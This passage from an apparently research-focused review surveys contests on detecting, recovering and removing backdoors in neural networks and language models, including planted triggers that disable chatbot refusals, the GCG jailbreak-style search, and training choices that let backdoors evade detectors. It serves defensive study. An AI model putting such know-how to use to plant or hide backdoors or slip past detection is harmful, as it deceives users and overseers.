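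Entrants had some feedback on their detectors' accuracy. Nafisi and colleagues compared every layer of the network as a starting point and tried many statistical distributions before settling on one, and they could not have made these choices without such feedback. They do not say whether the feedback came from labelled practice models. All their work was on a single known architecture, so the contest did not test whether detectors work on new ones.

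The gap between 79% and the near-perfect scores of 2022 exaggerates how much the unknown attacks mattered. The Rayan figure is accuracy, which depends on a cut-off as well as on the ranking that AUROC measures. The Rayan contest also allowed only one minute of computing per network, much less than K-Arm had used in TrojAI. Even so, the best entrants misjudged about one network in five when they did not know which attack to expect.

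### New training settings

An attacker may be able to evade a detector without inventing a new trigger. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, used the usual kinds of trigger and changed only how intensively they trained the model on the backdoor. Contest organisers tend to use ordinary training settings, which plant a backdoor reliably and with little compute. Attackers have no reason to restrict themselves to these settings, since they train a model only once and care more about avoiding detection than about saving compute.

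The researchers planted backdoors in versions of RoBERTa, a language model, trained either to judge whether film reviews were positive or to spot hate speech. The trigger was a rare word, a whole sentence or an unusual grammatical structure. For each combination of task and trigger, they trained some models with ordinary intensity, some more gently and some more aggressively.

Yan and colleagues then tested three detectors. Two of them, PICCOLO and DBS, use trigger inversion. The third was a version of the winning method from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, which computes the minimum, maximum, median, mean and standard deviation of each layer's weights. They trained it on 100 new models with ordinary settings, half of them infected. As a check, they first ran all three detectors on 140 models from TrojAI's round 9, and the detectors found 69% to 81% of the infected models.

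Three detectors, two tasks and three triggers give 18 combinations. Gentle training and aggressive training each made the backdoor harder to detect in 12 of them. In the worst case, on the hate-speech task, the 2022 method went from detecting every infected model to detecting none. PICCOLO found almost no backdoors in the film-review models even with ordinary training, so its detection rate there could hardly fall further.

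After gentle training, the search could still move towards the trigger, but the detector might find it and not flag it, because its effect was weaker than the detector was designed to look for. Aggressive training made the model respond only to the exact trigger, so the search had little to guide it. The 2022 organisers had deliberately trained their backdoors to be this specific, but here the training settings alone produced the same property.

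The weight classifier's failure is more surprising, because aggressive training changes the weights more than usual. But the classifier had learned to separate clean models from moderately trained infected ones, and the aggressively trained models were far from both groups. Its training set had no examples linking extreme changes to infection. Yan and colleagues suggest adding models trained at different intensities to the training set. That would probably help with these attacks, although an attacker could then look for another setting the developers had not included.

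These results seem to contradict the 2022 final round, in which detectors that worked on the weights kept nearly perfect scores against an unfamiliar method of planting backdoors. Different scoring may explain part of the gap. Yan and colleagues counted how many infected models each detector flagged at a fixed cut-off, whereas the 2022 finalists only had to rank infected models above clean ones. If the cut-off is 0.5 and a change in training makes every infected model score 0.4 and every clean one 0.2, the detector finds 0% of the backdoors but still has an AUROC of 1. The finalists could also study all 1,000 test networks together. Someone checking a single model has to use a cut-off, so the test by Yan and colleagues is closer to that situation.

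The study covers one language model and two tasks, each with two possible answers, so the figure of 12 in 18 may not hold elsewhere. TrojAI's data support the general point, as Reese and colleagues found that detection accuracy in many rounds varied with training settings such as the learning rate and the number of epochs (passes through the training data). In round 10, detectors correctly classified 94% of the models trained for fewer than four epochs, but only 75% of the others.

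Longer training went with lower accuracy in rounds 6, 10 and 13 but with higher accuracy in rounds 4 and 9, so a developer can't correct for the problem with a simple rule, such as treating models with long training as more suspicious. Other differences between the models may be responsible for the pattern, because the test team did not control all of these settings and the number of epochs partly reflects how quickly a model learned its task. Khilar's experiments showed that changes in training can also cause false alarms.

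### New architectures and tasks

Reese and colleagues conclude that the choice among well-known architectures often has little effect on detectors. In round 4, it shifted accuracy by only about half a percentage point on average, but other rounds showed larger differences. In round 11, detectors from the team Perspecta-IUB correctly classified 95% of the ResNet models, 77% of the vision transformers and 67% of the MobileNet models. In round 15, on question answering, the selected detectors correctly classified 94% of the models based on MobileBERT and 74% of those based on TinyRoBERTa.

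The teams had built their detectors for rounds that included all these architectures. Some detectors cannot classify models with a completely new architecture. The linear classifier of Huster and colleagues, for example, assigns a coefficient to each selected weight, and a network with layers of other sizes has no corresponding weights. The developers have to train a new classifier on labelled models of each new architecture.

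More labelled models do not always fix poor detection. In round 9, where training models had been scarce, Huster and colleagues later added the test-set models to the training data. Each of the nine classifiers, one for every combination of task and architecture, then reached an AUROC of at least 0.6, but the average was only 0.77.

Reese and colleagues tried to run detectors from earlier rounds on the round 11 models, which would have tested transfer over 18 months. The detectors could not load the models because PyTorch, the software library that both relied on, had changed in the meantime.

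Adapting a detector to a new task takes even more work. A detector for image classifiers is built for images as inputs and a list of class scores as outputs, so the test team could not run it on a text model without changes. Reese and colleagues report that the general approach often worked in a new domain, but only after the teams did a lot of work to adapt it.

Even adapted detectors did poorly on language models that follow instructions. Every detector submitted for the October 2024 round on such models had an AUROC below 0.6 and a cross-entropy above 1.0. *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge*, a 2026 bounty, likewise reports that every published scanner its organisers could run on their language model missed the backdoor, though this is their own account of their own backdoor.

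### Backdoors that work only some of the time

Contest organisers normally require a high attack success rate, but some attackers can manage with less. A backdoor that works on one attempt in three will still have an effect if thousands of people use the model, or if one person uses it many times. It may also need fewer poisoned training examples and leave a weaker trace.

Reese and colleagues tested this with models that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had trained for TrojAI and then left out because their backdoors were too weak. In the question-answering round, NIST scored infected models from 0 to 1 on how closely their answers to triggered questions matched the attacker's. A model had to score above 0.75 to be included. Most of the rejected models scored between 0.1 and 0.4, and none scored above 0.6.

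The test team ran every detector submitted to that round up to March 2024 on these models and compared their scores with those of the round's clean models. Most detectors did slightly worse than before, and the median loss of AUROC was less than 0.05. The detectors that were best on strong backdoors did not lose noticeably more than the others, so they had not won by specialising in strong backdoors. This is good evidence that, in question answering, detectors can find backdoors that do not work reliably.

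However, these weak backdoors were failed attempts at strong ones, and may contain traces of that training that a deliberately weak backdoor would not. The US Department of Commerce's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* page offers TrojAI's leftover models to other researchers, and warns that they may be poorly trained.

The results were very different in the language-model round of April 2024. The test team found 12 rejected models whose backdoors all had attack success rates below the required 95%, though some may still have worked most of the time. Four teams had detectors with an AUROC of 1.0 on the round's original test set, but their scores on these weaker backdoors varied widely, and the worst was close to chance.

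The perfect scores are less impressive than they sound. According to NIST's *llm-pretrain-apr2024*, the original test set had only 12 models, all based on Llama 2 with seven billion parameters, and the training set had two. A perfect score is still strong evidence that a detector is better than guessing. If six of the 12 models were infected, there would be 924 ways to choose which six rank highest, so a detector that ranked them at random would get a perfect score about once in 924 attempts.

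Ranking 12 clean and infected models perfectly is weak evidence that the detector is nearly perfect. If the scores of clean and infected models follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.9 would do this about 22% of the time, and one with a true AUROC of 0.8 about 6% of the time.

The test team chose each team's best entry on those same 12 models, which makes it more likely that luck raised the scores. If a team submitted ten detectors, each with a true AUROC of 0.9, and their results were independent, at least one would get a perfect score about 91% of the time. A team's entries usually resemble one another, so the real chance would be lower, but still higher than for a single entry. The scores were therefore likely to fall somewhat on any new set of models, even one with strong backdoors.

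The worst result, a fall in AUROC from 1.0 to about 0.5, is probably too large to be due to chance. If the 12 weaker backdoors were compared with six clean models, chance would typically move the AUROC of a useless detector by about 0.15, and that of a good one by less. But with so few models, the differences between the four detectors are hard to interpret, and the round cannot show how weak a backdoor has to be before detectors start to miss it.

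### Which changes detectors tolerate

Detectors have worked best when one part of the attack changed and the models otherwise stayed much the same. The sorted-weight classifier still worked with a new trigger on small networks with identical training, and the question-answering detectors still worked on weaker backdoors. Detectors also seem to have few problems with a familiar architecture in many rounds, if their developers have enough labelled examples of it.

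The detectors' clearest weakness is unusual training settings, which caused failures in both trigger inversion and weight analysis even when the triggers were familiar. Broad changes across the set of models, as in round 13, defeated every approach but one. That approach's success suggests that trigger inversion is the better choice when the defender has no representative examples. Results from the early image rounds and the Rayan contest are consistent with round 13, but several things changed at once in each, so it is unclear which change caused the failures.

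The attacker controls both the trigger and the training settings. Recognising a new trigger is therefore of limited use if the attacker can keep the old trigger and evade the detector by training the model differently.

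## What happened when entrants had to find the triggers in language models?

Most of the detectors described so far only indicate whether a model seems to have a backdoor. Since 2023, the organisers of several language model contests have told entrants that the backdoors exist and asked them to find the triggers. Entrants became very good at finding text that made the models misbehave, but this text was usually not the trigger the organisers had planted.

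### The 2023 challenge

The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023 used Pythia, a family of public language models that continue whatever text a user types. Entrants could work on a model with 1.4 billion parameters, one with 6.9 billion, or both. The organisers chose 100 harmful target outputs and trained each model to produce each output in response to any of its own ten triggers, so each model contained 1,000 backdoors.

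Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), whose team won the contest's track for smaller models, give an example in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*. When prompted with the sentence "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap", the model writes a command that replaces a harmless Linux program with a command shell. This would be dangerous if someone let the model operate a computer.

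The organisers gave entrants all 100 target outputs, the triggers for 20 of them, and the original Pythia model without the backdoors. That left 800 triggers to find, ten for each of the other 80 outputs. According to the Trojan Detection Challenge's page on CodaLab, teams submitted 20 guesses for each output, each between 5 and 50 tokens long. They practised on one model from late July, then had a week in November and five submissions to find the triggers in a new one. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, add that a method could use at most two days of computing on one A100 graphics card.

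### Two scores for a guessed trigger

The *reverse-engineering attack success rate*, or REASR, measures whether the guessed triggers make the model produce the target output. The organisers ran the model on each guess, always taking the most probable next token, and compared its output with the target. *Recall* measures how closely the guesses resemble the true triggers. The organisers ranked teams by the average of the two scores.

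Both scores use BLEU, a measure from machine translation that counts the words and short phrases two texts have in common. It is 0 for texts with nothing in common and 1 for identical ones. Maloyan and colleagues define recall for one target output as

recall = (1 / |*Y*|) · Σ over *y* in *Y* of [ max over *x* in *X* of BLEU(*x*, *y*) ]

where *Y* is the set of true triggers and *X* is the set of guesses. In other words, each true trigger gets the score of the guess most similar to it, and recall is the average of those scores. Suppose that a team finds one of the ten triggers exactly, and that its best guesses for the other nine each score 0.15 by luck. Its recall is then (1 + 9 × 0.15) / 10, or 0.235.

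No team's average reached that level. The table compares the winning entry with five published search methods. Its figures come from Maloyan and colleagues, except the one for random text, which comes from Straznickas and colleagues.

| Method | REASR | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Winning team | 98.7% | 16.7% |
| ARCA | 35.8% | 7.7% |
| GCG, published code | 6.8% | 10.9% |
| GBDA | 5.6% | 11.6% |
| PEZ | 5.2% | 10.5% |
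| UAT | 3.0% | 13.1% |
| Random text | – | about 14–16% |

Straznickas and colleagues' triggers forced every target output on their own computer. A few failed on the server because of a small difference in numerical precision, so the team's leaderboard scores were 97% and 98%.

Recall was barely above chance. Random sentences in the style of the known triggers score about 14 to 16%, because they share common words with the true triggers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a best result only 2.7 percentage points above a random baseline of 14%. If that whole margin came from exact matches, it would amount to about 25 of the 800 triggers, and Straznickas and colleagues report that nobody identified the true triggers. The published methods scored below the random sentences, probably because they produce jumbled tokens that share little with ordinary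 sentences.

The combined score hides this failure because it averages the two tasks. Recall contributed only about eight points to the winning entry's 57.7%, and random text would have earned seven or eight points for recall.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* also hypothesizes that the gap between forcing an output and finding its true trigger grows with model size. The 2023 results are a weak test of this because recall was close to chance on both models, so it had little room to fall on the larger one.

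### How the search works

The leading teams used versions of greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG, a method that other researchers had developed to make safety-trained chatbots comply with harmful requests. It starts with any short text and improves it one token at a time:

1. It uses the model's gradients to estimate, for every position in the text, which replacement tokens would make the target output more likely.
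2. It picks a random sample of the most promising replacements.
3. It runs the model on each of them to measure the real effect, since the gradient is only a rough guide when one token replaces another.
4. It keeps the best replacement and starts again.

This method applies trigger inversion to text. It has to check its estimates by running the model because a token, unlike a pixel, can't be changed slightly.

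The published version of GCG reached a REASR of only 6.8%, so the winners' improvements mattered a great deal. One was a better measure of progress. Straznickas and colleagues used a measure that gives the most weight to the least likely token in the target output, whereas the usual measure multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens. Suppose that one candidate trigger gives the four tokens of a target probabilities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.30, and another gives each of them 0.60. The usual measure scores the first trigger higher (0.29 against 0.13). But the model outputs the most probable token at each step, so the second trigger will produce the whole target, while the first may fail at the last token.

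They also tuned the search's settings, which cut the average time to force an output from 120 seconds to 17. A full entry needed 20 guesses for each of 80 outputs, or 1,600 in all. The tuning would cut the time for a full entry from about 53 hours, which exceeded the contest's two-day limit, to under eight hours.

Several entrants found that known triggers for some outputs were good starting points for finding triggers for others. Suri's *My submission to the TDC Trojan Detection Challenge* describes searches for one target output that kept producing other planted outputs. Starting each search from the known triggers for other outputs raised Suri's combined score from about 20% to 30%. Adding each newly found trigger to the starting points, along with many more runs, eventually raised it to 56%. Straznickas and colleagues found the same shortcut and sometimes needed only one to three steps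 to force a new output. Planting 1,000 backdoors in one model may have linked them internally, but nobody has explained how.

The shortcut barely improved recall. Suri kept searching after finding triggers that worked, then submitted the 20 that made the target most likely. This raised recall from about 13% to 16%, which is still within the range for random text.

### Why the true triggers stayed hidden

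Each output had only ten true triggers, but there are far more possible texts. Pythia has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so there are roughly 10^47 texts of ten tokens. If only one in 10^40 of them forced a particular output, there would still be ten million *unintended triggers*, texts that work although nobody planted them.

A search could still find the true triggers if they worked better than similar strings. Straznickas and colleagues tested this by starting their search at the true triggers and checking whether it moved away. On the 1.4-billion-parameter model from the final phase, it stayed at about 33% of them and moved away from the rest. The triggers where it stayed were *local optima*, meaning that the search found no small change that made the output more likely.

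In the practice model, only 5.5% of the true triggers were at a local optimum, a smaller share than in the final model. The organisers had trained the final model to resist standard searches, which probably explains the difference. This training also made unintended triggers harder to find, but the leading teams evidently still found them. More training of this kind might make the true triggers stand out, or it might make every search fail.

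A trigger that is a local optimum can still be hard to find, because a search that starts elsewhere may settle on one of the many unintended triggers. Straznickas et al. and Maloyan et al. each tried other measures of progress that might favour the true triggers, but none worked. Mazeika announced in *TDC 2023 Update* (2023) that the organisers would release the remaining true triggers so that researchers could test new ideas against them.

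The difference between a true and an unintended trigger matters most to someone investigating an attack. Suri points out that the exact trigger could help trace poisoned text on the internet to its source. Being able to force an output from a model is also weak evidence that anyone has tampered with it. According to *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025), most of the harmful suffixes that trigger searches find are by-products of ordinary training.

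A real defender would also know much less than the entrants did. The search needs a target output, and in practice nobody gives the defender a list of targets. Straznickas and colleagues add that a defender would usually have no example triggers and might not have the original model. They think deciding whether a model has been corrupted is probably much easier than finding the exact trigger, but the 2023 contest did not test this.

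### Five chatbots with secret suffixes

The 2024 contest at SaTML gave entrants no target outputs and no example triggers. Its organisers trained five copies of Meta's seven-billion-parameter language model, Llama-2, to be harmless chatbots. In each copy they planted a different secret string that switched off the model's refusals when someone added it to the end of a request.

*Competition Report* describes how the organisers poisoned 25% of the training data. Developers often train chatbots on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. An attacker among these people can write harmful requests that end in the secret string and mark the harmful answer as better. The model then learns to be safe in general but to comply with harmful requests when the string is present.

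A separate language model, called a reward model, scored the chatbots' answers, giving safer answers higher scores. The organisers added each submitted suffix to 2,300 private questions, averaged the scores of the answers and summed these averages over the five chatbots. The entry with the lowest total won. A suffix therefore earned credit only for making the answers more harmful, even if it closely resembled the true one.

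The table shows the results for the top three of the 12 teams with valid entries. TML and Cod are team names, and Krystof Mitka entered alone.

| Suffix | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 12.0 |
| True suffix | −12.0 | −7.1 | −5.9 | −5.2 | −7.5 | −37.7 |
| TML | −7.0 | −7.0 | −5.6 | −7.1 | −6.7 | −33.4 |
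| Krystof Mitka | −5.8 | −6.5 | −4.9 | −5.2 | −7.3 | −29.7 |
| Cod | −6.1 | −5.1 | −4.8 | −4.9 | 0.3 | −20.4 |

On four of the five models, TML and Mitka came fairly close to the effect of the true suffix, matched it, or beat it. The exception was Model 1, where no team found the true suffix, "CalatheaOrnata", which was by far the most harmful of the five.

### How two teams compared the five models

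A language model stores a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, for each token in its vocabulary. Llama-2 has about 32,000 tokens, and each embedding has 4,096 numbers. All five chatbots started with the same embeddings, and training then changed them a little. TML and Mitka reasoned that the embeddings of the tokens in a model's secret string would have changed unusually far, because those tokens appeared in a quarter of its training examples.

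TML compared the models in pairs. For models *r* and *s*, it computed the distance between the two embeddings of each token *i*,

*d*ᵢ = ‖*v*ᵢ(*r*) − *v*ᵢ(*s*)‖

and kept the 1,000 tokens with the largest distances. A large distance does not reveal which of the two models changed, so the team compared each model with all four others and kept only the tokens that appeared in all four lists. For example, the secret string of model 4 was "ILoveAppleJuice", and that of model 5 was "GlobalWarmingIsReal!". A token from "Apple" should differ between model 4 and every other model. A token from "Global" should differ between models 4 and 5, but not between models 4 and 1, so it drops off the list for model 4.

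This left between 33 and 62 candidate tokens for models 2 to 5. TML searched for five-token suffixes because they gave the best results. The full vocabulary allows 32,000^5 such suffixes, or about 3.4 × 10^22. A set of 50 candidates allows 50^5, or about 3 × 10^8, roughly 100 trillion times fewer.

The team started with a random suffix, replaced one token at random, and kept the change if the answers became more harmful, so it did not have to try every suffix. Any suffix has about 160,000 possible single-token replacements with the full vocabulary but 250 with 50 candidates, so a shorter candidate list makes a useful change much easier to find by chance. Model 1 had 480 candidates, which leaves 2.5 × 10^13 possible suffixes. This may be one reason the search did worse on that model.

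Some results contain parts of the true strings. For model 3, whose secret string was "SpyL4bb", TML submitted "broL4bbIll". For model 5, it submitted a suffix that starts with "Global" and ends with "IsReal".

Mitka's method was similar, but it averaged each token's distance from the other four models and considered only tokens made of ordinary keyboard characters. To find the right order for the candidates, Mitka compared the models' internal representations of whole strings, which is much faster than generating answers and judging them. Mitka recovered "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly and "GlobalWarmingIsReal" without its exclamation mark.

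Human guesswork helped with the latter. A month before the deadline, the organisers had revealed that the strings contained no spaces and that some were readable English. For model 5, only "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out clearly in the comparison, and Mitka guessed that "Global" and "ing" completed the phrase.

Unintended triggers turned up in this contest too. Models 1 and 4 often refused in nearly the same words, so TML used gradients to search for suffixes that made this refusal less likely. On model 4, this produced a suffix that scored −7.1, more harmful than the true suffix's −5.2, and shared no tokens with it. The organisers' leaderboard shows that a suffix from the team A_struggling_day also beat the true one on model 4, with a score of −6.0, although the organisers write that no entry besides TML's beat a true suffix.

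### How much the comparison depends on the contest

The SaTML organisers point out that a defender is unlikely to have several models that started from identical embeddings and were then trained on different poisoned data. Ordinary training also changes embeddings, and the other four chatbots were useful because they had gone through almost the same training as the suspect one. Comparing them with it cancelled out much of that change, as Khilar's clean reference models did. A defender with only the original Llama-2 could not cancel it out this way.

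The share of poisoned data was also unusually high. The organisers cite earlier research in which poisoning 5% of the data was enough for this attack, and they leave open whether the winning methods would work at that level. The embeddings would probably change less with a fifth as many poisoned examples.

The team Cod used an evolutionary search instead of comparing embeddings. The search repeatedly combined and altered the team's five best suffixes, and used GCG to improve them. Cod scored each suffix by how likely the model became to give a set of harmful answers, which the team had collected from an older poisoned model. This method worked on four of the chatbots but failed on model 5, where its suffix barely made the answers less safe. Cod's result better indicates what a defender without similar models could achieve, although this defender would still have to know that the backdoor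 switches off refusals.

The 2023 entrants could also compare their model with a clean one, but they had no similar success. Straznickas and colleagues report that they could not work out what had changed inside the model because the organisers had trained it to resist searches. The number of backdoors probably mattered as well. A single short string in a quarter of the training examples should leave a much clearer mark on a few tokens than 1,000 different triggers, many of them made of common words.

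### Backdoors in code-writing models

The Competition for LLM and Agent Safety, held at NeurIPS in 2024, had a task similar to that of the 2023 challenge. *CLAS 2024*, by Xiang, Zeng and colleagues, describes two tracks on recovering triggers. One used a language model that writes computer code, and the other used an AI agent with backdoors that made it take harmful actions.

*MLRC-Bench* (2025), a test of whether AI agents can do machine-learning research, includes the task on code models and gives its rules. In the practice phase, entrants had a model with five known pairs of triggers and targets. In the test phase, the models had tens of pairs, and entrants knew only the targets. A trigger could have at most ten tokens and had to produce the malicious code when added to any programming request. The scores were again recall and REASR.

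The winning team came from VIPL, a Chinese research group that described the result in *VIPL's Team Wins First Place* (VIPL, 2025). The team's REASR was 12.1% higher than the runner-up's. VIPL does not report recall, so readers cannot tell from the announcement whether the team found the planted triggers or only other texts that had the same effect.

The team combined gradient-guided search and jailbreak techniques with *membership inference*, which tests whether a model saw a particular text in training. This could help distinguish planted triggers from unintended ones that force the output equally well, which the 2023 entrants failed to do, because planted triggers were in the training data and unintended ones normally were not.

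### Jane Street's puzzle

In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street launched a puzzle in which entrants had much less help. The firm had planted backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters, and in a small warm-up model with seven billion. Entrants did not know the triggers, the outputs or what kind of behaviour to look for. They could download the models, or send them prompts through an online service that also returned some of the models' internal activity.

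An entrant's blog post, *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, summarises the results that Jane Street published after the challenge. Kruger (2026), in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, puts the number of entrants at about 100.

| Model | Trigger | Hidden behaviour | Entrants who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | The first 15 digits of pi | Writes out the golden ratio in words | about 15 |
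| Model 1 | A grid of dots and letter Os | Works out the next step in the Game of Life | 3 |
| Model 2 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 0 |
| Model 3 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 0 |

In the Game of Life, cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. Model 1 treated any suitable grid as a starting position, went through its cells and wrote out the next position. This kind of trigger has no fixed wording, so searching for a single secret phrase would be the wrong approach.

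Entrants found the warm-up model's behaviour by *weight amplification*. If *W*₀ is a set of weights in the original model and *W* is the same set in the suspect one, the amplified weights are

*W*₀ + α(*W* − *W*₀)

An α of 1 gives the suspect model, and a larger α exaggerates whatever the extra training changed. *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1* found that the warm-up model began to recite the golden ratio consistently at an α of about 5 and wrote gibberish at 10.

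Once entrants knew the output, they could guess that the trigger had something to do with mathematics. The trigger was broader than Jane Street had intended, since general mentions of pi often set it off. Two entrants ran GCG from random tokens with the golden ratio as the target, as they describe in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*. Nearly all the triggers they found contained the word "pi". Unlike in 2023, the texts that forced the output gave a clue to the true trigger.

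### Finding the Game of Life

*looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1* describes how one entrant spent about a month testing prompts and examining internal activity without solving any of the large models. On the last day, the entrant compared the weights of model 1 with those of the original DeepSeek-V3. The entrant used singular value decomposition to split the difference into directions ordered by size, then checked which tokens in the vocabulary matched the largest direction in each layer. In layers 3 to 5, many of these tokens contained the letter O, often next to a dot. The entrant used Google's model Gemini to generate prompts from the tokens, and a small grid of dots and Os revealed the behaviour.

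Kruger ran the same kind of comparison and saw the same tokens, but they appeared among many other common symbols and fragments of Chinese, Japanese and Korean text. Kruger dismissed them all as noise, picked out the English word "October", and wrongly concluded that the trigger was the date October 2025. The weights contained the answer in both cases, but the method doesn't show which of the highlighted tokens matter.

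In March, Kruger announced solutions to all three large models. The main evidence was that each model normally refused to write "I hate you" 100 times, but complied after a particular opening line. In May, after Jane Street had announced the winners, Kruger reported that all three answers were wrong. The models had complied because the opening lines suggested roles for them to play.

Other entrants made similar discoveries. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports that model 1 wrote less secure password code when its instructions began "Current year: 2025." The effect disappeared without the colon or with the year 2026, as it might with a precise trigger, but the single word "Hello." also produced it. Jane Street warned of several such false leads, including prompts that made the models respond as if they were Claude, Anthropic's chatbot.

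Control experiments did not always expose a wrong answer. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes how two entrants used amplified weights to guess an output for each large model, then searched for triggers that would force it. The search succeeded on the intended model, worked less well on the other backdoored models they tried, and found no reliable trigger on the original DeepSeek-V3. These results seemed to show that the output had been planted, but the output they found for model 1 was endless repetition of the token "ODE", which has nothing to do with the Game of Life.

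Their controls ruled out quirks that DeepSeek-V3 already had, but not side effects of the extra training. As with the 2022 winners, ruling those out would have required a clean model with the same extra training, and Jane Street did not supply one.

Their attempt also casts doubt on Kruger's belief that weight amplification would have clearly revealed the Game of Life. The two entrants amplified the weights of all three large models and got encyclopaedia-like text in several languages. They may have used the wrong settings, but the method that worked so well on the warm-up model does not seem to scale up easily.

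*A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge*, the July 2026 bounty, gives entrants better material for comparison. Five of its seven models are decoys, one demonstrates the mechanism openly, and one has the hidden trigger, so entrants can check whether a suspicious response also appears in the decoys. The organisers call the puzzle self-verifying because the right sentence sets off the backdoor. The 2023 results suggest that this check isn't enough, since a sentence that works may not be the planted one. The organisers also committed to their answer cryptographically before the launch, so anyone can later confirm what they planted.

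### Looking for the planted text itself

Some newer methods look for evidence that the attacker's text was in the training data, instead of searching for any text that produces the backdoor behaviour. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that backdoored language models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. Their scanner gets the model to reproduce some of this text, then looks for phrases that cause unusual patterns in the model's attention and outputs. It therefore starts with candidates likely to come from the attacker, whereas the 2023 searches started with random tokens or known triggers.

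*Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) criticises earlier methods for never showing that they find the true triggers. Its own method excludes words that naturally go with the target response. In a film-review classifier, for example, "terrible" would push almost any review towards a negative label without being a trigger. The method reportedly recovers the true triggers in the paper's tests.

A defender may also learn something useful from text that doesn't set off the backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) includes a test on a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The method's top suggestions were phrases such as "you are now deployed". None of them triggered the behaviour, but they would give an investigator a good idea of what to try next. For another model, which dropped its safeguards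 when a request stood between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, the method suggested role-play as an archaic character. The 2023 entrants, by contrast, found hundreds of texts that forced the right outputs but learned almost nothing from them about the planted triggers.

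## Can a contest test the removal or the explanation of a backdoor?

Someone who learns that a model has a backdoor but can't discard the model may want to repair it, or at least find out what triggers the backdoor and what the attacker wanted. Several contests have asked entrants to do one or the other.

### Why a repair is hard to score

In a detection contest, the organisers know which models they infected, so they can mark every answer right or wrong. They can't score a repair this way. They can add the planted trigger to some inputs and count how often the attack still works, but this tests only the triggers they know about. A repaired model might get a perfect score and still respond to a slightly different patch, or to a trigger that training created by accident.

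A removed backdoor may also come back. *Logit Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (Yang, 2026) presents a method for repairing image networks. It prunes the channels most closely associated with the backdoor, to reduce the risk that later fine-tuning will reactivate it. Yang also tests the method on backdoors that stay dormant until someone compresses the network. A contest that tests each network only once, right after the repair, would miss both problems.

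Removal scores also count ordinary performance because the easiest way to stop a backdoor is to ruin the network. A network that answers at random will rarely give the attacker's target. One goal of CSAW HackML, a student contest, was to repair a network so that it had a low attack success rate and high accuracy on clean images (NYU, 2020).

### TrojAI's removal rounds

TrojAI combines the two measurements in a score called Fidelity:

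Fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × accuracy after / accuracy before

ASR is the attack success rate. If a repair cuts it from 100% to 10% and accuracy falls from 90% to 81%, the repair has removed 0.9 of the attack's success and kept 0.9 of the model's accuracy, so Fidelity is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A repair would also score 0.81 if it removed the backdoor completely but lost 19% of the model's accuracy, or if it kept all the accuracy but left the attack working 19% of the time. A border agency would probably prefer complete removal even with the lower accuracy, while someone sorting holiday photos would probably rather keep the accuracy.

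The test set also includes clean models, which have no attack to remove, so Reese and colleagues set the first factor to 1 and score only the accuracy that remains. For language models, they replace accuracy with the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

In the image round of June 2024, a simple method that pruned weights had a Fidelity of 0.52. Attacks still worked 24% of the time, and accuracy on clean networks fell to 51%. A method from the research institute SRI did much better. It compares the network's internal activations for each incoming image with those for 300 reference images, then replaces the incoming image's activations with corrected ones. Attacks worked only 7% of the time, and accuracy was 96% on infected networks and 98% on clean ones. Reese and colleagues give the SRI method's Fidelity as 0.94 in the text and 0.97 in a table, but the table's other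 figures fit 0.94.

This result has two limits. SRI trained its method on 288 networks from an earlier round, half of them infected, and used images carrying the infected networks' triggers. Few defenders have such images, and Reese and colleagues question whether it is realistic to rely on them. The method also corrects the network's behaviour as it runs and leaves its weights unchanged, so anyone who copies the network without the correction also gets the backdoor.

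Other TrojAI teams changed the weights. SEAM, short for Selective Amnesia, retrains the network on clean examples with random labels until the network forgets both its normal task and the backdoor. It then restores the normal task by training on a small set of correctly labelled examples. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, or even whether the network has a backdoor.

Language models proved much harder to repair. On a December 2024 leaderboard for instruction-following models, the best entry had a Fidelity of 0.52, and attacks on its repaired models still worked 66% of the time. Even 0.52 overstates how well it removed backdoors, because a clean model earns 1 if the entrant leaves it alone, and the leaderboard's averages imply that about three in seven of the models were clean. An entry that did nothing would therefore have scored about 0.43, and three of the seven entries scored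 less than that.

The entry that weakened the attacks most cut their success rate to 40.5%. But its models scored only 25% on MMLU, the score expected from random guessing on four-option questions, while the best entry's models scored 58%. The first entry would have won the round if entries had been judged on attack success alone, even though its models were practically useless.

Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal remains unsolved. The methods can reduce the threat, but a defender can't be certain that the repaired model is clean. The scores for language models are more discouraging, since most of the attacks survived the best repair.

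### The IEEE removal contest

The IEEE Trojan Removal Competition was only about repairing image classifiers. IEEE Computer Society (2023), which funded it, reports that 44 teams made 1,706 valid submissions and that six teams beat the best published methods. A team from the Harbin Institute of Technology in Shenzhen won the $5,000 first prize. After the team's repair, the attacks succeeded on 0.12% of triggered images.

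The organisers added a measure that Fidelity lacks, called poisoned accuracy: the share of triggered images that the repaired network classifies correctly. Suppose a network classified a stop sign with a sticker as a speed-limit sign before the repair and classifies it as a give-way sign afterwards. The attack has failed, but a car using the network may still not stop. The winner's poisoned accuracy was 98.14%, so only about 1.7% of triggered images got a wrong label other than the attacker's.

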